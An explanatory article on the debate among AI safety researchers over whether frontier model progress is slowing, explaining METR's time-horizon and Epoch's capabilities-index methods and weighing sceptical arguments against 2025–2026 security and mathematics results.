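# Is AI progress slowing? How AI safety researchers disagree about new models and the evidence

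## What is in dispute, and how progress is measured

Since late 2024, AI safety researchers have argued about how fast the most capable AI models are improving. Their plans depend on the answer. If models are close to a plateau, where new ones are little or no more capable than earlier ones, governments and companies have time to learn how to test and control them. They have much less time if progress is speeding up. The argument is mainly about large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, prove theorems and carry out long jobs on a computer with little help. When a new model comes out, researchers draw different conclusions from the same scores about whether progress has slowed, held steady or sped up. By late 2026 they disagreed mostly over whether it was steady or accelerating.

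### Who takes part

Two nonprofits do much of the measuring. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and collects scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Both have ties to the companies whose models they measure. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it access to models. Google DeepMind paid for the research paper behind Epoch's main index, and members of its safety team helped write it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, though Epoch holds full rights over the index itself.

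Other participants mostly interpret the evidence. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they have bad aims. The AI Futures Project writes detailed forecasts. Its best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, and *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a successor called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Safety staff at the AI companies see models before the public does and report on them in system cards, the long documents on abilities and risks that accompany a release. Much of the arguing happens on two web forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, where employees of all these organisations post alongside independent writers.

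### How the argument began

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger training runs were improving models less than AI companies had hoped. The Information wrote that an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg then reported diminishing returns at several leading companies. Time gathered the reactions. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's methods, said that the field had hit the wall he had been warning about since 2022. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said that gains from bigger models had levelled off. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that the company had seen no "deviations from scaling laws", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall".

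Nearly everyone quoted had a stake in the answer. A slowdown would have frightened investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have helped Sutskever's new company, which had less computing power than its rivals. The Epoch AI staff who spoke to Time were more measured. Ege Erdil thought that scaling alone might be insufficient, since each tenfold increase in scale had always needed new innovations, but he did not conclude that overall progress would slow. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, had the impression from conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic that people there had expected a model able to write a PhD thesis, so some of the disappointment came from high expectations. None of the outside commentators could inspect Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

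### Three ways to improve a model

The reports of 2024 were about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers give the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. They repeat this over trillions of words. Researchers at Baidu showed in 2017 that adding data and computing power to such systems improves them by mathematically predictable amounts, and OpenAI called these regularities "scaling laws" in 2020. Anthropic's spokesperson was defending the scaling laws, which describe how well a model predicts text but don't describe how much more a person can do with a better predictor.

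Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks comes later. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a mathematics question with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program checks them, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Since no human has to check the answers, developers can run the process at very large scale. The method is harder to apply to tasks whose results a program can't verify, such as writing a good essay or making a wise business decision.

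Inference compute is the computation spent while a model answers. A model can use more of it by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or by trying a problem several times and picking the best attempt. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, made this approach famous. Time noted that people at OpenAI had reportedly called it "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that its gains came without a larger pretraining run. A company pays for pretraining once per model but pays for inference with every question.

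In December 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl already doubted how far longer reasoning could improve AI models. In their essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised under the same title, they argued that longer reasoning helps where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in coding. But if a model translates badly into a rare language because its training data lacked the idioms, they argued, reasoning cannot supply them.

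The three contributions are hard to separate afterwards because developers changed several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning as changes that came within the same few months.

### The releases

These are the models that matter most in what follows. OpenAI makes the GPT models and o3, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini.

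- 27 February 2025: GPT-4.5, the former Orion.
- 16 April 2025: o3, a reasoning model in the line that o1 began.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5.
- November 2025: Gemini 3.
- 24 November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5.
- December 2025: GPT-5.2, a response to Gemini 3, as The Express Tribune reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 AI model after 'code red' to counter Google competition*.
- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic (2026) presented as strong in software engineering and office work.
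- 7 April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, open only to a handful of organisations.
- 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
- 9 July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, after a preview that the US government had asked OpenAI to restrict.
- 1 September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
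- 9 November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one underlying model with and without the strictest safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.
- 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday use.

### Four things that "slowing" can mean

People who say AI progress is slowing may mean any of four things. Each new model may improve on the last by less than before (smaller gains per release). The best available model may improve less in a year than it used to (smaller gains per year). The same amount of money may buy less improvement (smaller gains per dollar). Or scores may keep rising while users get little more done (gains that do not reach real work). Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

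Gains per release can shrink while gains per year stay the same. If the best models improve by 12 points a year on some scale, two releases a year bring 6 points each and six bring only 2 each, so a user who judges by launches will see a sharp slowdown even though the yearly pace has not changed. Actual releases have come closer together in a similar way. Sevilla pointed out to Time that GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and used roughly a hundred times as much computing power, while GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because a trend line with one point per model gives extra weight to periods with many launches. Epoch AI guards against this by also fitting its trends to daily values, which it fills in between one record-setting model and the next.

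How large an advance seems also depends on whether cost is counted. Citing OpenAI, Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That may look like a modest step to someone who wants the smartest possible model, but the lower cost makes it a large one for a business that pays by the task.

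That example is about the cost of running a model, while the reports of late 2024 were about the cost of training one. Even if the scaling laws hold, returns on training spending diminish, because each equal improvement requires multiplying computing power by the same factor and so costs more than the last. Gains per training dollar can therefore fall for years while gains per year hold steady, if companies raise their spending fast enough.

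METR's *Progress Report* (2025) shows the gap between scores and real work most plainly. It describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers used early-2025 AI tools on some tasks in their own projects and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. The same report notes that the ability of AI systems to do software tasks on their own may have grown faster than its long-term trend. Both findings can be true, and newer tools have long since replaced the ones tested. Usefulness could also keep growing for some time after capability stops improving if, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl argued, applications lag far behind what models can already do.

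### METR's time horizon

Judging whether yearly gains are shrinking requires a scale that stays usable as models improve. Ordinary benchmarks often reach saturation within a year or two, which means the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

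The first step is to assemble tasks and time people on them. The original collection had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, collected more than 800 timed attempts, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks without such timings, it relied on researchers' estimates.

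Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. METR counts each attempt as a success or failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

METR then fits a curve to these results, separately for each model. The formula is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model's record. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives exactly one half at zero. So when t equals h, the predicted chance is 50%, which makes h the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the predicted chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

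For example, an invented model might have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6, with task length measured in base-2 logarithms so that each doubling counts as one unit. A 60-minute task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6), or 65%. The chance is 77% at 30 minutes and 35% at four hours. The curve reaches 80% at about 24 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon. This is a fifth of the 50% horizon, a realistic ratio given that Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

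METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date, on an axis where every doubling takes up the same space. A straight line on this chart means that task length is growing exponentially, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. In its first paper, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. People who call progress "steady" usually mean a straight line on this chart, so even "steady" progress means that task length, in hours of human work, keeps doubling. Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter, would bend the line upward.

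METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on competent people who are new to the work. When METR gave tasks from its own codebase to outside contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a horizon measured in maintainers' hours would be far shorter.

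As of late 2026, the most serious limit is the shortage of long tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail too few in the collection. In January 2026 METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate 14 earlier models, with results mostly within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). By May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's figure, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together. That is less reassuring when the newest and most debated figure lies beyond the range the tasks can measure.

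### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation differently, by combining many benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on 41 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Suppose two pupils sit different exams. Their marks alone don't show who is better, but if enough other pupils have sat both exams, the examiner can use their results to work out how much harder one exam is and put both pupils on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 179 models as the pupils and 38 benchmarks as the exams.

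The formula closely resembles METR's:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models whose ability is near its difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. While METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, Epoch infers it from the scores, fitting all the C, D and α values together to best reproduce the recorded results.

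Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different discrimination. The discrimination is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a puzzle test. The expected scores are as follows.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten points of ability add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The gain would therefore look modest to a sceptic who checked only WeirdML, and much larger if a model maker advertised only the ARC-AGI result.

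The ECI scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit size. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions. A model at 150 facing a benchmark at 145.4 gets the same 72% as a model at 50 facing a benchmark at 45.4. Halving all the abilities and difficulties while doubling every α also leaves the predictions unchanged. All these versions fit the data equally well, so Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call a rise from 140 to 154 a "10% improvement". Gaps can still be compared with each other. If one model's lead over another is twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, it is twice that gap on every version of the scale.

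Whether equal gaps represent equal progress is more disputed. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

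Gregory Lewis went further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (EA Forum, August 2026). He argued that talk of "hitting the wall" or "improving exponentially" requires a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". AI, he argued, has no such scale. The objection is strong against the ECI, because the even spacing of its scale comes partly from the choice of a logistic curve. Stretching the top of the scale and changing the curve to match would keep the models in the same order but bend the trend. The objection is weaker against the time horizon, whose unit is an hour of human work, although going from one hour to two may not be as big an advance as going from one week to two.

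The ECI also has practical weaknesses. Epoch tends to overestimate the difficulty of new and very hard benchmarks because they have few good scores on record. Companies can train models for particular benchmarks. A model that excels in one field may get a low overall score. And since Epoch refits everything whenever results arrive, a model's score can shift a little even if nobody has retested it.

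### Anthropic's version

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced the AECI, its own variant of Epoch's ECI. It uses the same statistical method and starts from Epoch's public code, but its data cover about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests and models appear in both the public and the internal data, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores but cannot reproduce the published numbers.

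Anthropic built the index to detect acceleration in its own models. It takes the best configuration of each model that advanced the company's frontier, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier. A ratio above one means progress has sped up. The result depends on where the analyst puts the break between the two lines, so Anthropic tried three places. It depends even more on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic named as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the new model, so its score, which the later slope depends on, has a wide margin of error.

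## The case that progress is slowing or narrower than scores suggest

Few people who hold this view deny that test scores have risen. Some doubt that the scores measure anything users care about. Others accept the gains but think they are limited to what developers trained the models to do. Writers on LessWrong made both arguments in March 2025, within weeks of the release of GPT-4.5. Later events have weakened some of their claims but hardly affected the rest.

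### Flat results at a security company

In June 2024, Dean Valentine and three friends began building software that searches large codebases for security holes, a job companies otherwise pay penetration testers to do. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, the team replaced GPT-4o with it, and the software soon scored near the top of the team's internal test. The new model made fewer basic mistakes and judged the severity of flaws better. Valentine tried nearly every major release that followed but saw little further gain. An October update to Claude brought a small improvement, Claude 3.7 brought a smaller one, and OpenAI's reasoning models made no significant difference to the test or to his developers' success in finding new bugs. The scanner kept improving, but through ordinary engineering. Founders of other AI start-ups, in unrelated industries, told him they had seen the same thing.

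Valentine's test covered work that public security benchmarks left out. Those benchmarks consisted at the time of questions about isolated blocks of code, or explicit challenges in applications of under a thousand lines. In a real audit, the model has to navigate a codebase too large to read at once, work out what the application needs to protect, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails. Valentine therefore thought auditing was a good test of whether models were improving outside narrow programming exercises.

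He considered three explanations for the gap between his results and the published scores. One was that companies might be cheating by training on the benchmark questions. He wrote that the incentives were strong, that nobody had ever been sued over it, and that almost every benchmark OpenAI and Anthropic cited at launches had a public test set. He guessed that this explanation was partly true.

Another was that benchmarks had stopped tracking usefulness. A person's IQ score helps predict how they will do at work, partly because people don't train for IQ tests. But developers optimise models for short academic puzzles, so a high score on them may be a much weaker predictor of anything else. Valentine planned instead to watch how well Claude played Pokémon, because the game sometimes requires a player to remember something from half an hour earlier.

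He also suspected that the models were clever enough but that training had taught them to sound smart in conversation. When his team told the models to report only flaws that an attacker could reach in a live product, they kept listing "potential" problems. Someone chatting with a model can ignore these, but a company whose product relies on thousands of model calls sends false alarms to security engineers who already have too many real ones to handle.

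Employees of two AI companies replied in the comments. One, from Google DeepMind, in effect rejected Valentine's first explanation and accepted his second. This person had looked into an earlier allegation that test data had leaked into training, and described several safeguards against leaks. Some leaks were still possible, because papers and blog posts quote benchmark questions without marking them. But the employee also wrote that the company does "hill climb" on well-known benchmarks, meaning it keeps adjusting its models to raise those scores, and that benchmarks mostly no longer predicted usefulness.

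An OpenAI employee who ran evaluations of o3 objected to Valentine's description of recent progress: "I think you are saying 'bullshit' when you mean 'narrow'." The employee argued that the evidence for large gains in mathematics and tightly scoped coding was overwhelming, but that the public evidence on broad, fuzzy tasks was weaker. The employee considered how far the narrow gains would generalise a very important question. This states the sceptical case better than Valentine did, because it doesn't require anyone to have faked anything.

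Two other replies weakened his evidence. The search company Kagi keeps its own test questions private, and a commenter pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44% on them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% and GPT-4.5 69%. Cheating can't easily explain those gains, but the questions are short and self-contained, the kind Valentine considered uninformative. Other commenters blamed the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. OpenAI's o1 was a poor agent without a scaffold designed for it. A tester who worked on the same security problem had seen the same flat results, and his team was still debating whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or the team had not yet learned to prompt them.

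### Why gains might stay narrow

Earlier the same month, Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) had proposed a mechanism that would produce the pattern Valentine saw. Ruthenis accepted the scaling laws, but he expected the improvements from pretraining to have less and less to do with general intelligence. He thought reinforcement learning would make models reliable tools for particular tasks whose results can be checked. On other tasks it would give a one-off boost at best, and models would fail outside their training environments.

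A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones. Ruthenis thought that a language model's abilities were instead limited to problems whose solutions appear in its training data and problems very close to those, so it could manage only one of two tasks that look almost identical to a human expert. On this account, people overestimate how far models generalise because they have a poor idea of what the training data contain. They also credit models with the results of their own judgement, as when a reader picks out the good suggestions from a model's brainstorming.

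If so, long projects should be especially hard, because a growing codebase or plan looks less and less like any template the model has memorised, and the model loses track of what it is doing. In the comments, Ruthenis made a testable prediction that each generation would have a fixed range only slightly longer than the last, and that each gain would take steeply more computing power. A critic believed that models had been getting better at staying on track through long tasks in general, and that training on many varied environments would continue this. Neither denied that the range would grow, so a rising time horizon doesn't settle the disagreement by itself. But the size of the rise counts against Ruthenis's "slightly". METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours in 2025, and by May 2026 the best models had gone beyond METR's longest tasks.

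Gavin Leech, who writes an annual review of AI safety research, put rough numbers on the doubt at the end of 2025. He divided apparent progress into five parts:

- real gains in general ability;
- contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data;
- optimisation for a small set of benchmark examples;
- optimisation, through reinforcement learning, for a small set of useful tasks;
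- cheating by people.

He thought it reasonable to give each of the five parts 20%, "with low confidence". On that split, if a benchmark score rose ten points, two would come from general improvement and another two from real improvement confined to the tasks that developers had chosen. These figures are a guess. The even split suggests he had no reason to favour one part over another, so it shows how uncertain a well-informed observer was and shouldn't be used to discount anybody's scores.

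Leech had more specific reasons to doubt that 2025 was an unusually fast year. He thought new abilities were arriving more slowly than in 2024, which had been extremely fast, and good forecasters who had recorded predictions for 2025 had been too optimistic. The largest pretraining runs had disappointed, and models with smaller runs but better later training had beaten them. After two years of trying, nobody had clearly shown that training on checkable tasks improves work on uncheckable ones. Agents had become useful for coding and searching the web, but not for much else. He also noted that the leading companies were close together, whereas *AI 2027* had described one pulling away because its own AI supplied better training data and research ideas.

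Leech's measurements gave a less gloomy picture than his list. He plotted the three measures he distrusted least. Epoch's index rose in a straight line, and METR's time horizon grew exponentially. The third, ADeLe, rates a model by how rare its level of ability is among people. Level 3 means one person in a thousand, and each further level is ten times rarer, so even straight-line growth would be rapid improvement. Growth on that scale had been faster than exponential but was slowing to what might be a straight line. He concluded that progress in 2025 was at least as fast as in earlier years, and that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful". The ADeLe data also showed that models had become more uneven across different abilities, which fits the idea of narrow gains better than that of a plateau.

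### The dated predictions

Unlike most sceptical essays, *A Bear Case* makes forecasts that later readers can check. Ruthenis wrote that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. He expected this pattern to continue through GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, with "meaningless benchmark jumps" but no major change. He imagined those later models coming from pretraining runs about 1,000 and 10,000 times larger, perhaps by 2029.

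The forecast was wrong about the models that carry those names, as GPT-6 Astra's "critical" rating for cybersecurity shows. But it was really about pretraining, and Ruthenis had already noticed that OpenAI seemed to be planning to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products. Developers have since changed pretraining and later training together, so outsiders can't separate the effect of pretraining to test his claim. Ruthenis's own view had shifted by September 2026, when he wrote in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that larger models are better at nearly everything, including skills that are hard to measure, and that the limit was how much further and faster companies could scale them.

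He overestimated the models on one short-term point. He mostly expected them to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. Leech reported then that scores on its hardest tier had risen from 4% to 12%.

Ruthenis also expected a stream of misleading or cherry-picked reports that AI had produced innovations on its own. He did not think longer reasoning would lead to mathematics being solved, but wrote that if it did, he couldn't estimate the consequences and "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions."

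He still worried about the risk. He expected language models in the 2030s to be useful tools with established niches. He also expected somebody to discover a different and far more dangerous approach, probably in that decade, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of it. His overall guess was 5 to 15 years. A commenter doubted that a new approach was necessary, since small improvements add up. In one public contest, participants had cut the training time of a small language model fifteenfold through 21 changes, none of them a breakthrough.

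### Security work since then

Valentine's finding did not last. A reader later asked in his thread whether his experience had changed since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Someone replied "Completely different" and called the vulnerabilities "we're finding with the most recent codex models" crazy (Codex is OpenAI's line of coding models). That was almost certainly Valentine, since the question was about his results and the person who answered was describing work inside a company that looks for vulnerabilities.

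Other people in the field had similar experiences. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws, a few of them decades old, in some of the most heavily tested software. According to the company's account, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026), older automated tools feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks, while the model read the code, looked at past repairs, and searched for similar mistakes that nobody had fixed. That is close to the understanding Valentine had found missing. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, said he had found more bugs in a few weeks with Claude Mythos than in the rest of his life, according to Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*.

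Carlini works for the company that makes the model, and outsiders have raised objections. A penetration tester reviewed the most common ones in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the EA Forum. The objections were that cheaper models could identify the same bugs in one comparison, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on benchmarks, and that Mythos found only one minor flaw in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program. The tester accepted the cURL result but cited contrary reports from Firefox and Palo Alto Networks. The first two objections cast doubt on how special Mythos is, but they don't help the case that progress has slowed, because they imply that several models can now do this work. A better reason for caution is that databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have actually exploited are growing much more slowly than databases of known ones, as METR notes in *How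 much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Many of the new finds may be of little use to attackers, or defenders may fix them first.

The models now pass Valentine's own test of whether they generalise, but he may have picked the wrong test. A former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026) called vulnerability research perhaps the software problem best suited to language models, because it is full of recurring patterns, has a large public record to learn from, and gives quick feedback on whether an attack works. The researcher added that AI companies publish their results on it and have the money to buy better ones. In 2025 a commenter had suggested to Valentine that companies were probably investing much less in security than in coding. If they then focused on security, someone who believes in narrow gains would have predicted the improvement. The episode does rule out the claim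 that models had stopped improving at demanding real work.

### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis had said that AI progress in mathematics could prove his forecast wrong, and others also thought such progress was distant. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). He thought the obstacles probably included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. By February 2026 he had decided that he had misjudged even the existing models, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

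By August 2026, METR had found that three problems from well-known lists of open problems had been resolved that year with AI's help, including the Jacobian conjecture. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found a singularity, a point at which the equations break down.

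In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes the machine-checked proof and notes that researchers posted simpler versions within days. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, and Claude constructed one that does not.

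Between those two came the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed.

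These proofs contradict parts of the sceptical case. Ruthenis expected reports of AI innovation to turn out to be unfounded when checked, but these are valid. He also described AI competence as confined to the "immediate surroundings" of solutions in the training data. Taken literally, that is wrong too, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to learn from. The phrase could be read broadly enough to include such a proof, but then the claim would rule out little. A proof of 17 million lines is also hard to reconcile with the view that agents fail once a project becomes complicated.

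It is fairer to ask how much of the work the AI did. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in a simpler mathematical setting and then steered the search towards one in which he thought two ideas might combine. He says that a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. So an expert directed the search, but the model did more than fill in details. The Navier–Stokes result built on a long human research programme. It also led to a dispute over credit. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on related problems, accused OpenAI of foul play.

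The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues, about an earlier OpenAI result, that a solved problem shows models are getting smarter only if older models have tried it and failed. Otherwise the company may have searched through many open problems until it found an easy one, or may simply have learned to prompt its model better. A similar doubt applies to the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026, each on a problem that had seen no progress on its main question for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) observed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried a hundred in total, each success cost up to $20,000, which is still cheap for a question that had been stuck for ten years. The missing failures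 therefore matter less for judging whether AI is useful to mathematicians than for judging how fast its ability is growing. The Riemann hypothesis allows a rough comparison with an earlier attempt, which Claude made and Anthropic published that August. The proof came three months later, though the two efforts may have differed in more than the model.

### New results and new ideas

By the summer of 2026, sceptics had mostly stopped disputing that AI could do research mathematics and were instead asking what kind of mathematics it could do. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and judged the models nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. Ruthenis made a similar argument in September, after the Navier–Stokes result but before the three later ones. He called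 everything AI had produced in mathematics "conceptually stale", by which he meant laborious constructions that no human had managed but that were assembled in predictable ways from known pieces. He found it telling that AI had solved a problem as big as Navier–Stokes before contributing even a small new concept.

A commenter suggested telling the difference by how long other experts take to understand a proof. They struggle for weeks to absorb the new ways of thinking in the best mathematicians' great work, whereas people who know the field can see at once what the model did in an AI proof. Ruthenis could plausibly put two of the later results in his category, since the invariant subspace paper is a counterexample and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an algorithm that other researchers simplified within days. The Riemann proof is not a counterexample, and no expert has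 been able to read it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." The proof may contain a deep new idea or an enormous amount of routine argument, and until someone works out which, it can't support either side on this point.

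There is some reason to be suspicious of Ruthenis's standard. In 2025 he said his forecast would be undermined if AI solved mathematics, and in 2026 he said it would be undermined by conceptual novelty. Solving famous problems isn't the same as solving mathematics, so he hasn't strictly contradicted himself, but he did change the standard after models began to meet the old one. Most people also fail to meet the new one. Leech said that AI mathematics in 2025 drew new implications from existing facts and techniques, and that most human mathematics probably does the same. Litt asked whether a model could invent something like a scheme, one of the founding concepts of modern algebraic geometry, and whether he could do so himself. Ruthenis concedes that "novel" and "stale" may not be quite the right division, and one commenter recalled mathematicians finding small new ideas in AI solutions to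 problems posed by Paul Erdős.

He has already conceded a lot. In his 2025 essay he predicted that AI would yield tools with niches. In his 2026 post he grants that current methods can reach unboundedly superhuman hacking and "workmanlike" mathematics, and can improve AI models along existing lines at superhuman speed, with effects perhaps on the scale of the industrial revolution. He still denies that these methods lead to runaway improvement in every field, which he thinks would require new concepts. If models can produce such concepts in mathematics without limit, he wrote, they may be able to do so everywhere, including in the design of a new kind of AI. He made a large concession in the comments, where he allowed that language models could eventually make a leap like the invention of the transformer, which is the design behind today's models and most people's example of an idea that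 changed the field.

### Tasks that are hard to check

The OpenAI evaluator's claim that the gains are real but narrow has held up best. The big results of 2026 came from work with clear feedback. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and an attack on a program works or fails. These results show how far training can go where a computer can check the answer, but they provide almost no evidence about strategy, judgement or good writing. Ruthenis still holds that abilities trained this way do not carry over to other tasks, and suspects that the training may even damage some general skills. Neither claim has become easier to test, because tasks without a reliable check are hard to measure as well as hard to train on.

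A commenter pointed out that successive Claude models got better at Pokémon, although Anthropic had apparently not trained them on it. This is a small piece of evidence against the view that progress is narrow. Valentine had chosen the game in 2025 as a measure he would trust. Ruthenis guessed that the skill came from training on other computer tasks. He thought it unimpressive because the game lays out the steps in order and stops a player from straying far from them. He would be more impressed if a model completed a long task in which it had to work out the steps itself and notice when it was going wrong.

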